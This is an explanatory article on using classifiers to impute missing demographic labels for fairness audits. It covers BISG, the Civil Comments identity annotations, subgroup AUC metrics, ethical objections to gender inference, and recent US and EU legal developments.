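# Filling in missing demographic labels with a classifier, and what this does to fairness measurement

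## What the missing labels are and how a classifier fills them

The usual way to check a model for fairness is to compute the same statistic for two groups and compare the results. A lender compares the share of men and the share of women whose loan applications its model approves. A website compares how often its filter removes harmless comments about Muslims and harmless comments about anything else. Both comparisons need an identity label on each record, which gives the record's group on a protected attribute such as race, gender or religion. Even simple statistics need such labels. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) gives the example that American women earned 85% of what men earned in 2024, a figure nobody could calculate without knowing the workers' genders.

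Most published fairness methods assume complete demographic labels, but Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) find in their survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, that labels are often incomplete in practice. Sometimes the law restricts collecting them. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains that American credit card and auto lenders must show that they do not discriminate by race but generally may not ask applicants their race. Sometimes people decline to answer because they distrust the institution or see no reason for the question. If nobody recorded the labels, someone has to add them by hand, which costs money. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) had raters judge the toxicity of 1.8 million online comments but obtained identity labels for only 450,000.

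Hospital records also have gaps, even though hospitals do ask patients for demographic information. *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* reports that ethnicity is unknown in 14.91% of NHS emergency care records, about half of which are coded "not stated". In the eye-disease dataset of *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation*, ethnicity is missing for 47.4% of patients.

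Dropping the unlabelled records is a problem because the people in them differ from those with labels. In the NHS data, younger patients and those with minor complaints were more likely to have no recorded ethnicity. Patients without a recorded ethnicity in the eye dataset were also younger (a median age of 61 against 65). Small groups also have few labelled records. Borkan and colleagues count 2,499 comments that mention transgender people, about 21% of them toxic, so any measure of how well a filter catches toxic comments about this group rests on roughly 530 comments, even though the annotated dataset is unusually large.

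The alternative is imputation, which means filling in the missing labels with a model's estimates. Dong and Wang apply the term only when the predictions are used to audit or describe an existing process and to draw only aggregate conclusions. Using the same predictions to decide which advertisement a particular person sees would not count as imputation.

### Three meanings of "identity label"

A demographic label can record what a person reports about themselves, what other people perceive, or what a text mentions. These often disagree. A woman named Alex reports that she is a woman, but a recruiter who has seen only her name may take her for a man. A label for what a text mentions describes the text rather than its writer. Borkan and colleagues, for example, showed raters a comment and asked questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" A comment labelled "Muslim" may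 come from a Muslim, from someone attacking Muslims or from someone reporting the news.

The right label depends on how the suspected unfairness arises. For a wage gap between men and women, Dong and Wang recommend self-reported gender. For discrimination by recruiters who look candidates up online, they recommend perceived gender, because recruiters react to what they see in the candidates' photographs. Using self-reported gender in that case would be more respectful of the candidates, but it would measure the wrong thing. In a third case, a filter that has learned to associate the word "gay" with abuse responds to the words in a text, regardless of the author's orientation.

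Datasets don't always make clear which kind of label they hold. Dong and Wang warn against merging a list of names tied to sex assigned at birth with one tied to self-reported gender, because a classifier trained on the mixture predicts neither. Official records can also conflict. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* compares race and ethnicity in health records with Census Bureau data for 5.86 million patients, and finds that some labels disagree and others are missing.

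### The procedure in five steps

Suppose a website has 100,000 comments and runs a filter that removes abusive ones. The website's operators want to know whether the filter is more likely to remove a harmless comment if it mentions Muslims. The filter is the audited model, the model whose fairness is in question.

1. Annotate a subset. Raters read 5,000 of the comments and mark the ones that mention Muslims. These 5,000 records form the annotated subset.
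2. Train the attribute classifier. This is a second model, separate from the filter, and it learns to predict the raters' marks from the text.
3. Score the rest. The attribute classifier gives each of the other 95,000 comments an imputed score between 0 and 1 for mentioning Muslims.
4. Form groups. The simplest method is a threshold: a comment that scores above 0.5 gets the hard label "mentions Muslims" and every other comment goes into the comparison group. Alternatively the analyst keeps the scores, and a comment scored 0.3 counts as three tenths of a member.
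5. Compute the gap. The analyst works out how often the filter wrongly removes harmless comments in each group, and subtracts one rate from the other.

A plug-in estimate treats the imputed labels as if they were true. The last step also needs a second kind of label, which records whether each comment is actually harmless. A lender that only wants to compare approval rates doesn't need this second label, because its own files show whom it approved.

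### Training on the same data, or borrowing outside tables

In the example above, the attribute classifier learns from part of the dataset that it will later complete. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* does this with the records of 5,309 children treated for staphylococcus infections at two Atlanta hospitals. The classifiers predicted race (Black, White or Other) from facts about the child and their census tract, and the researchers set aside 554 labelled records for testing. The best two methods, logistic regression and k-nearest neighbours, got about 84% of these right. K-nearest neighbours gives a record the most common label among the labelled records that resemble it. The classifiers did worst on the "Other" category and, in a separate prediction of ethnicity, on Hispanic children.

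A lender with no labels at all cannot train anything this way, and has to bring in knowledge from outside. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, estimates race from a surname and a place of residence with the help of census tables. It came out of research on health disparities, and American financial regulators later adopted it for fair-lending checks. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula. For a person with surname s living in area g, the probability of belonging to racial group r is

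P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the groups r′. The first factor, P(r | s), is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r. The second, P(g | r), is the share of the whole of group r that lives in area g. It is easy to mistake this for the share of the area's residents who belong to group r, which is a different number.

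In a made-up example with only two groups, 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are White. A person with this surname lives in an area that is home to 4 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its White residents. The product for Black is 0.3 × 0.0004 = 0.00012, and for White it is 0.7 × 0.0001 = 0.00007. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.63 that the person is Black. Adding the address to the surname has changed the more likely group from White to Black.

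The multiplication is valid only if surname and place are independent within each racial group, meaning that once a person's race is known, their surname gives no further information about where they live. Xin and colleagues call this assumption strong and often implausible, and point out that relatives who share a surname may live near each other. An extension called BIFSG adds first names, which requires another independence assumption.

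A classifier trained on the annotated subset is less accurate when the unlabelled records differ from the labelled ones, while BISG is less accurate when the lender's customers differ from the people in the census tables. The lender can't check for that second difference without some labelled customers. Another advantage of the annotated subset is that each record contains both the person's demographic group and the audited model's output. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, prove that without some records of this kind, no attribute classifier can guarantee a meaningful estimate of the gap.

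### Measuring the audited model

A subgroup metric is a measure of performance or outcome computed within one group, and a gap is the difference in that metric between two groups, or between one group and everyone else. Three common metrics are simple rates. Here, a "positive" decision is one that grants or detects what the model is meant to grant or detect, such as approving a loan or flagging a comment as abusive.

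The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a positive decision, so a low value means few loans get approved or few comments get flagged. The true positive rate is the share of real positives that the model classifies as positive, so a low value means it rejects many creditworthy applicants or misses much of the abuse. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that the model classifies as positive, so lower is better. If a filter removes 40 of 200 harmless comments that mention Muslims and 80 of 800 other harmless comments, its false positive rates are 20% and 10%, a gap of 10 percentage points.

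All three rates change when the operator moves the threshold for a positive prediction. Borkan and colleagues wanted measures that don't depend on the threshold, so they built them on the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Their three versions differ in where the examples come from. "Background" means all the data outside the group.

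| Measure | Positives from | Negatives from | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | The model cannot tell toxic from harmless comments within the group. |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the background | the group | Harmless comments about the group outscore toxic comments elsewhere, so false positives are likely. |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the group | the background | Toxic comments about the group score below harmless comments elsewhere, so false negatives are likely. |

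An early version of the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a public comment-scoring service, shows why one number would not be enough. Borkan and colleagues tested it on sentences generated from templates. For the word "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98, so it separated toxic from harmless sentences containing the word almost perfectly. Its BNSP AUC was 1.0. But its BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with the word outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not. A later version raised the BPSN AUC to 0.91. The three AUCs barely change, however, when all of a group's scores shift upward by too little to put any pair in the wrong order.

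### Measuring the attribute classifier

The attribute classifier also makes mistakes, which are described with separate terms. For example, it might assign hard labels to 1,000 records whose true group is known.

| | Truly in the group | Truly outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as in the group | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Labelled as outside it | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

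Sensitivity is the share of members that the classifier labels as members (180 of 250, or 72%). Specificity is the share of non-members that it labels as non-members (630 of 750, or 84%). Precision is the share of records labelled as members that are members (180 of 300, or 60%). Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct (810 of 1,000, or 81%). Sensitivity is calculated in the same way as a true positive rate, but using "sensitivity" for the attribute classifier and "true positive rate" for the audited model avoids confusion.

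The scores behind the labels are calibrated if, among the records scored p, a share p really belongs to the group. Suppose this classifier scored every record in the first row of the table 0.6 and every record in the second row 0.1. It would be calibrated, since 180 is 60% of 300 and 70 is 10% of 700. The scores would also add up to the correct group size, 250, whereas counting the hard labels gives 300.

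Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Their "accuracy" column shows precision, as the term is used here, which is nearly the same for the Black and Hispanic labels, at 73.9% and 74.0%. Sensitivity, calculated from the counts in the same table, is about 65% for Black voters and 79% for Hispanic voters.

These figures don't determine how accurate the fairness measurement will be. The 1,000 records could be loan applicants, with the lender's model approving 90 of the 180 members whom the attribute classifier found. If the lender's model rejected all 120 outsiders labelled as members, the group's measured selection rate would be 90 out of 300, or 30%. If it approved all 120, the rate would be 210 out of 300, or 70%. The table is the same in both cases, and so are the sensitivity, specificity, precision and accuracy calculated from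 it. The measured gap depends on what the lender's model did with the mislabelled people, which the table doesn't record.

Real data support this. Xin and colleagues matched their voters to average car insurance premiums by postal code, age and gender, and compared each group's premiums with those of White voters. Using imputed instead of reported race overstated the Black–White gap by 29% and understated the Hispanic–White gap by 6%, although the imputed Black and Hispanic labels were almost equally precise.

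Awasthi and colleagues trained seven attribute classifiers to predict gender on a standard census dataset, then used each one to estimate the gender gap in the true positive rate of a model that predicts income. The true gap was 11.5 percentage points. The classifiers' accuracies ranged only from 82.7% to 84.5%, but their estimates of the gap ranged from 10 to 20 points. Accuracy would have been a poor guide to choosing among them. The least accurate classifier came closest to the true gap, with an estimate of 12.0 points, while the one that estimated 20 points ranked third in accuracy. The most accurate did fairly well, at 12.4 points, and seven classifiers with such similar accuracy on one dataset cannot show that accuracy is irrelevant.

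## Deciding whether to infer identity at all

An organisation that lacks identity labels should first find out whether it can do without a classifier. The most direct alternative is to ask people how they identify, which lets them choose their own labels. But answering is usually voluntary, and the people who answer differ from those who don't.

Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 women and 700 of 1,000 men, and afterwards asks all of them for their gender. If 60% of the approved applicants reply but only 20% of the rejected ones, the lender hears from 400 women, 300 of whom were approved, and 480 men, 420 of whom were approved. The measured approval rates are 75% and 87.5%, a gap of 12.5 percentage points instead of the true 20, even though everyone who replied answered truthfully. Asking for gender on the application form would help, where the law allows it.

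Sometimes another organisation holds self-reported labels. North Carolina's voter file records race, for example, and a lender could match its customers to the file by name and address. Some matches will be wrong, people who never registered to vote will be missing, and the people listed gave their race to an election office rather than to a lender.

A trusted third party can reduce the privacy problem. The lender sends its decisions to an outside body that holds the labels, and gets back only group totals. But someone still has to collect the labels, and totals for very small groups can reveal information about individuals. The lender also can't examine the individual cases behind a gap between groups.

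The last alternative is to measure fairness on the annotated subset alone. This is sufficient if the subset contains enough members of each group, but it often has too few members of small groups.

Some organisations have none of these options. Dong and Wang name the Internal Revenue Service and the Patent and Trademark Office among American agencies that often cannot collect race or sex. Such an agency may have to choose between imputing these labels and not measuring fairness at all.

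### Legitimacy and validity

Dong and Wang try to separate two things people can mean when they call gender prediction wrong. Legitimacy is about whether a prediction should have any authority over the person it describes. They define a gender prediction as illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. Validity is about what conclusions a measurement supports. If an oppressive state built a classifier that identified its victims with perfect accuracy, the predictions would be valid but still illegitimate.

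By this definition every gender prediction is illegitimate to some degree. A wrong prediction misgenders someone, and even a correct one assumes that an outsider can decide a person's gender. Classifiers also make expectations about gender harder to change. You can argue with an acquaintance about how women look, but a classifier keeps its decision boundary until the developer updates it. Dong and Wang cite research on transgender people who use automated gender prediction to check whether they pass, and who then have to fit the software's standard. Many classifiers also have only two labels, "man" and "woman", so they can't classify a nonbinary person correctly.

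An inference that is illegitimate in this sense may still be permissible. Dong and Wang draw on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that every restriction of a right needs a justification, but only an unjustified restriction violates the right. An audit might provide that justification if its measurement is valid and does enough good.

### Which sexism imputation can measure

Whether the measurement is valid depends on the kind of discrimination. Dong and Wang use the writer Julia Serano's distinction between traditional and oppositional sexism. Traditional sexism favours men and masculinity over women and femininity. Oppositional sexism targets people who depart from gender norms, and includes transphobia and homophobia.

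Traditional sexism often depends on what gender someone appears to be. A man who harasses women in the street may also harass a nonbinary person he takes for a woman. A recruiter who prefers men goes by the name on the résumé. Perceived gender is the right label in such cases, and a classifier can estimate it.

Oppositional sexism can also go undetected in the same data. Suppose an employer hires half of its cisgender applicants and rejects every transgender one. A classifier sorts 2,000 applicants into 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with ten transgender applicants in each group. The employer hires 495 people from each group, so the measured gender gap is zero. Correcting the classifier's mistakes wouldn't reveal the discrimination, because the measurement only compares men with women.

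Dong and Wang allow a partial exception for a classifier that recognises visible signs of gender nonconformity, because it could detect some discrimination against people who look nonconforming, whatever their identity. They want researchers to develop other methods for detecting the rest.

### Generated images, films and names

Their three case studies show that how objectionable imputation is depends heavily on the application. In the first, researchers ask an image generator for pictures of doctors or nurses and count how many look like men. The people in the pictures don't exist, so the count can't misgender anyone, and perceived gender is the only gender they have. Imputation is therefore least objectionable here, although it still repeats assumptions about what a man looks like. Some researchers reduce this problem, but don't remove it, by comparing the images with clusters of reference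 pictures instead of labelling each one.

In the second case, researchers measure men's and women's screen time in films by running a gender classifier on the frames. Actors are real people, so the objection about misgendering applies in full. The measurement is also doubtful, because audiences judge characters by voice and dialogue as well as by faces. One project added an "androgynous" label, but used it both for frames showing several genders and for frames the model classified with low confidence. Dong and Wang think identifying the actors and looking up their biographies would probably be more valid, but they note that facial recognition raises its own ethical concerns.

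The third case is inferring identity from names, which researchers have done to study who publishes academic papers and who gets cited. These are again real people, and they can't contest a label they never see. Names are also ambiguous. "Juan" is a man's name in Spanish, but it is also the Latin-alphabet spelling of a character common in Chinese women's names. Dong and Wang would limit the claim to "perceived gender based on name" and ask people like the recruiters in question how they read the names. This suits an audit of résumé screening, but it would be less suitable for a study of pay among people whose employers know them well.

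### The case for refusing

The stricter critics reject the trade-off altogether. Keyes argued in 2018 that no system can respect transgender people while deciding their gender without their consent, and called the idea "a contradiction in terms". If people have authority over their own gender, using even a perfect classifier takes that authority away, so improving accuracy does not answer the objection.

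In a 2024 paper on names, Gautam and colleagues consider it unacceptable to impute real people's gender. They find it marginally acceptable to test a language model with invented names, because this misgenders nobody, though they worry that it reinforces folk theories of what names reveal. They also doubt that name-based measurements are valid, because names don't map exactly onto genders and researchers mix up different aspects of gender. Evaluating a classifier requires self-reported data, and the results may not carry over to other populations. The choice of categories also affects the conclusions.

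Dong and Wang answer that analysts can reduce the first problem by averaging scores instead of assigning hard labels, and the next two by defining narrowly what they predict. They concede that the last problem affects all research on discrimination. But their answer on self-reported data is incomplete. If an organisation can collect self-reports from some people to test its classifier, it should explain why it doesn't ask the others.

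Privacy is another reason not to infer identity. An audit may publish only averages, but to calculate them the analyst first creates a score for every person. Someone could leak those scores or use them for another purpose. Dong and Wang note, for example, that an advertiser could use BISG to target individuals. A list of people who are probably gay or probably Muslim can hurt those on it even when it is wrong about them. Transgender people may also bear much of the harm from an audit that compares only men with women, even though such an audit will not detect most of the discrimination against them.

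Dong and Wang accept most of this, but they reply that refusing to impute gender can also harm people. Where there are no self-reports, a ban on imputation can leave discrimination against women uncounted. They add that opponents of anti-discrimination law can exploit a blanket claim that imputation is invalid. The remaining disagreement is about whether a benefit to some people can ever justify overriding other people's authority over their own gender, which evidence about classifiers can't settle. Dong and Wang's argument does depend on whether anyone will act on the result, because they don't count a valid measurement as a benefit in itself.

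### Race, and identities mentioned in text

Dong and Wang confine their argument to gender but think much of it may apply to other attributes. The advice to match the label to the form of discrimination applies directly. They cite Hanna and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that perceived race matters for racial profiling and self-identified race matters for public health statistics.

Missing categories carry over as well. Until a revision in 2024, federal standards required the government to classify people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). An audit that uses tables built on the old categories cannot show discrimination against Arab Americans as a separate gap. It counts them as White, so if the lender treats them badly, the White average falls and the gaps between White customers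 and other groups look smaller.

The argument from self-determination is harder to apply to race than to gender. It relies on the claim that people have authority over their own gender, but race also depends on ancestry and on how other people classify a person. Still, inferring someone's race can insult or endanger them, and France and many other European countries avoid codifying racial categories at all.

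Labeling identities mentioned in text is closer to labeling the generated images, because a classifier that marks a comment as mentioning Muslims doesn't assign a religion to anyone. The objection applies again when the comment is about its author ("as a gay man, I...") and the website stores the score with the account name. A website can avoid most of this harm by storing the scores without user identifiers.

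### The Ally case and American credit law

The best-known use of imputation in law enforcement is the Ally case. Ally Bank financed car loans that dealers arranged, and it let the dealers mark up the interest rate it had set. In December 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department alleged that Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers had paid higher markups than White ones. Ally had no record of its customers' race, since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, generally bar lenders from collecting it except for mortgages, so the government estimated race with BISG. Ally agreed to pay $80 million in compensation and an $18 million penalty, and similar cases against other lenders followed until 2016.

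Critics attacked the method at once. In 2015 Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee published a report with "junk science" in its title. Xin and colleagues describe two studies that give the critics some support. Both used mortgage data, where self-reported race is available for comparison, and BISG tended to overstate disparities. But they also cite research on loan approvals in which proxies understated disparities, so the errors don't always strengthen the government's case. Dong and Wang stress that many of the critics wanted to curtail the CFPB's powers, which may be true but has no bearing on whether the estimates were right.

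The settlement also went beyond imputation as Dong and Wang define it, because the government used the same probabilities to decide which individual borrowers to contact about compensation. One borrower's misleading surname hardly affects an average over thousands of loans, but the resulting mistake matters a great deal to that borrower. In 2018 Congress repealed the CFPB's guidance on this kind of auto lending.

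Disparate impact, the legal theory behind the case, has since lost most of its federal support in consumer credit. Under this theory, a neutral policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm. Regulation B had referred to this "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The CFPB published a final rule removing it from Regulation B on April 22, 2026, and the rule took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The bureau had already told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes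 to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

The change is not settled. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit against the rule on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Disparate impact liability also remains under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws. Consumer Finance Monitor therefore expects the largest effects in areas such as credit cards, personal loans and car finance (*CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026).

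Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under federal housing law, but they need BISG less because they must collect applicants' race. Car lenders do need BISG, but they now have less reason to measure disparities. A lender that operates in a state with its own disparate-impact rules still has a legal reason to check.

### Insurance, hiring and the European Union

Insurance regulators have been more receptive to inferring identity. A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate, and the state's draft testing framework provides for inferring race. New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of 2024 also discusses how insurers should test for discrimination. Xin and colleagues explain that such rules let insurers either work with the information they have or infer protected status by accepted statistical methods.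 But they warn regulators not to treat inferred race as a neutral substitute for actual race.

New York City takes the opposite position on hiring. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has told auditors not to use imputed or inferred demographic data. If an employer has too little data, the auditor may use test data from elsewhere. A résumé-screening company can therefore use imputation for its internal checks, but not for the required audit.

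In the European Union the main question is whether an organisation may handle sensitive data at all. Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data, such as race, religion or sexual orientation, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not serve the purpose. Providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias and must not share it with other parties, which makes the third-party arrangement difficult. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

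Inferring a demographic label doesn't avoid the legal restrictions on sensitive data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a person's sexual orientation counts as sensitive data. But gender is not on the EU's list of sensitive categories, so ordinary data protection law governs a gender audit.

### The proposals to stop collecting race

BISG depends on the government continuing to ask people their race, and two American proposals from 2026 would reduce how often it does so. In September, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed restricting the demographic questions on the census form. The bureau argues that the count exists to apportion seats in Congress and should be "colorblind". The rule would bar questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census, according to The Census Project's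 *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). Every census since the first, in 1790, has recorded race. The public filed nearly 150,000 comments by November 2, and most opposed the proposal.

BISG uses surname and area tables that the Census Bureau compiles from census answers. Without new answers in 2030, analysts would have to keep using tables from 2020 or earlier, even as people moved.

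In the earlier made-up example, an area held 4 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its White residents, which raised the probability that a person was Black from 0.30 to 0.63. If the area now holds 2 in every 10,000 of each group, the address adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.30. An analyst using the old table would still calculate 0.63. The errors would be worst in neighbourhoods that had changed quickly, and nobody could look up which neighbourhoods had done so.

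The American Community Survey, a separate and continuous survey, could keep its race questions. But it reaches only a sample of households, so its figures for small areas are much less precise. Terri Ann Lowenthal, a former staff director of the House committee that oversees the census, adds that the census is the benchmark for other samples (reported in Grossi, 2026, *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*). Without its race data, an error in the survey sample's racial make-up would be harder to find and correct.

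The second proposal comes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Since 1966 the commission has required companies with at least 100 employees to report each year how many workers of each sex and race they have in broad job categories. In July it voted 2–1 to propose ending these reports, along with similar ones from unions, schools and local governments. The EEOC (2026) argues that it doesn't need the data to enforce the law and that the reports burden employers. It also argues that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to improve their numbers, and that requiring employers to classify workers by race may be unconstitutional. The commission could still request records when it investigates a particular complaint.

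Losing these reports would affect fairness measurement even though BISG doesn't use them. In 2005 the commission made self-identification, rather than the employer's visual judgement, the preferred way to record race. Many employers therefore hold self-reported labels, which they could use to audit a hiring or promotion model directly or to test an attribute classifier. The proposal would also remove the related record-keeping rules, so some employers would probably stop asking employees about their race. That would leave more employers relying on imputation without self-reported labels to check it against.

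Both were still proposals in mid-November. The Census Bureau must send Congress its list of topics by April 1, 2027 and the exact questions a year later. Michigan Public expects court challenges. A new president could also reverse the census plan after taking office in 2029, but would have little time before the count.

### When each side would accept imputation

Dong and Wang would accept imputation if it helped address discrimination in a way the organisation couldn't reasonably achieve otherwise. The analyst would have to predict a narrow concept that fits the suspected discrimination, report only aggregate results and minimise harm. They would reject imputation for a trivial question, for decisions about individuals, or when the organisation could simply ask people. An audit that uses perceived gender to check résumé screening for discrimination could pass this test, while a general-purpose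 tool that assigns a gender to every customer would fail.

Keyes objects that the people being classified have not consented, and promising to use the inferences only in aggregate does not change that. Gautam and colleagues object to inferring identity when the people are real. Someone who shares their view can still audit the résumé screener by sending it identical applications under invented names, or by asking candidates to report their own gender. However, they cannot examine past decisions about people who were never asked their gender.

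The critics of the Ally case instead questioned whether estimated labels can support large penalties. Their objection is weaker when a lender uses imputation privately to decide where to look than when the estimates determine who pays and who receives compensation. A lender that finds a suspicious gap through imputation can review the pricing policy behind it without deciding any one customer's race.

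## Choosing what to annotate and which records

Before a classifier can fill in missing labels, people have to label some of the records. This means deciding which identities to ask about, how to store the answers and which records to send to raters. The Civil Comments dataset, which Borkan and colleagues annotated, is a good example because its labels are public and widely used.

Civil Comments was a commenting plugin for independent news sites. When it shut down in 2017, the company released its archive of public comments from about 50 English-language sites, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Jigsaw, the Google unit where Borkan and colleagues worked, added the labels for toxicity and for the identities mentioned in each comment.

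### What the raters answered

Raters labeled each comment's toxicity as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". They also answered a question about each identity category, ticking every identity that the comment mentioned.

| Category | Options |
|---|---|
| Gender | male, female, transgender, other |
| Sexual orientation | heterosexual, homosexual, bisexual, other |
| Religion | Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, other |
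| Race or ethnicity | Black, White, Asian, Latino, other |
| Disability | physical, intellectual or learning, psychiatric or mental illness, other |

These are the 24 identity columns in the released data, as listed in Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*. The paper's list leaves out "Asian", although its results include that group. Borkan and colleagues wanted to cover a broad range of identities, but only those that raters could recognise accurately and that came up often enough to measure. They used human raters rather than a keyword search because raters also catch indirect mentions, such as "same-sex marriage".

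The raters saw each comment without the one it replied to. "They should all go home" therefore gets no identity label, even if "they" clearly meant Muslims in the original thread. Labels made this way suit an audit of a filter that reads one comment at a time, but not an audit of one that reads whole threads.

Some later users have misread the labels. *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (2023) describes them as the gender, race and religion of the comments' authors, which nobody recorded. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) points out that even a toxic comment labelled with an identity may be insulting someone else.

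### Labels as shares of raters

The dataset stores each label as the share of raters who chose it. If three of ten raters ticked "Muslim", the comment gets 0.3. Most users apply a threshold, which turns 0.3 into "no" and makes 0.6 and 1.0 the same "yes". The threshold excludes more comments about groups that people often mention indirectly than about groups they usually name.

It also matters whether a share of exactly 0.5 meets the threshold. The Kaggle competition that used this dataset counted a comment as toxic if its share was at least 0.5, but Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023), in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, require more than 0.5. Suppose 40% of all possible raters would tick "Muslim" for some comment, and four raters chosen at random see it. The chance that at least half tick it is 52%, but the chance that more than half do is 18%. With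 ten raters, the chances are 37% and 17%.

Four raters is a realistic number; the example record on Hugging Face's page had four. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) reports up to ten toxicity raters per comment, and more for some. The data include the number of raters for each comment, so an analyst can check how many raters a share of 0.5 is based on.

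Disagreement among raters is not always error. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had at least ten people judge whether each of 115,737 Wikipedia discussion comments contained a personal attack. They argue that some comments have no single correct answer. They trained some classifiers on the share of raters who saw an attack in each comment, and others on the majority's verdict. In all four comparisons, the classifier trained on shares predicted the majority's verdict better, though sometimes only slightly. Storing the shares is therefore worthwhile even for an analyst who will apply a threshold later. Developers who train only on comments where raters agree discard this information.

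The answers also depend on who the raters are. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) gave 25,500 comments from this dataset to three groups of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people and a control group of people who were neither. Five raters from each group judged every comment. The average toxicity ratings of the African American and control groups differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of comments, and the figure for the LGBTQ and control groups was almost the same. Of the comments with differences this large, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the groups' averages matched. Some of these differences are due to chance, since each group had only five raters per comment. The differences went in both directions, so they mostly cancelled out in the overall averages.

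If raters disagree more about whether a comment is harmless when it mentions Muslims, a filter's measured false positive rate for such comments depends more on which raters the website hired.

### Two million comments or 1.8 million

Later papers often count about two million comments in this dataset, not 1.8 million. TensorFlow's figures explain the difference:

| Part | All comments | With identity labels |
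|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,804,874 | 405,130 |
| Validation | 97,320 | 21,293 |
| Test | 97,320 | 21,577 |
| Total | 1,999,514 | 448,000 |

The 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues report are the training part alone, while their figure of 450,000 comments with identity labels is a rounded total for all three parts. The correct share of comments with identity labels is 22%, not the quarter that dividing these two figures gives. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) uses training-part figures for both numbers, 1.8 million and roughly 400,000. The count of 2,499 comments that mention transgender people also comes from the training part. Duchêne and colleagues count 2,759 across all three parts.

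### Why even this dataset is small

About 532 of those 2,499 comments are toxic. Suppose a filter catches 80% of them. The standard error of a rate p measured on n comments is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/532), or 1.7 percentage points. The true rate probably lies within about 3.4 points of 80%.

Few organisations can pay raters to read 400,000 comments. A subset of 10,000 with the same mix would contain about 60 comments that mention transgender people, 12 or 13 of them toxic. If a filter catches 80% of such toxic comments, an estimate of that rate from 12 of them has a standard error of 11.5 points, so the analyst could hardly tell this filter from one that catches 60%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many comments.

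Imputation could enlarge the sample of comments about transgender people with little extra annotation, because all two million comments already have toxicity labels and a classifier could find more of the relevant ones. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that includes Civil Comments, suggests inferring the groups of the roughly 1.5 million comments without identity labels, though for training toxicity models rather than measuring them. Adding records reduces random sampling error but not a classifier's systematic mistakes.

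Merging small groups is another way to get larger numbers. WILDS combines transgender, gay, bisexual and other labels into one LGBTQ group. But the full dataset has more than four times as many comments labelled homosexual as labelled transgender, so a filter could perform badly on the transgender comments without much effect on the combined result. Analysts can also leave small groups out. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) keeps only groups with at least 25 records and reports how many groups remain. Even 25 toxic comments would give a standard error of 8 points in the example above.

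### Preselected comments

Borkan and colleagues used models from earlier rounds of identity labelling to preselect some of the comments, so that raters would see identity mentions often. This enriched sampling makes good use of the raters' time, but the annotated subset no longer has the same mix of comments as the full dataset.

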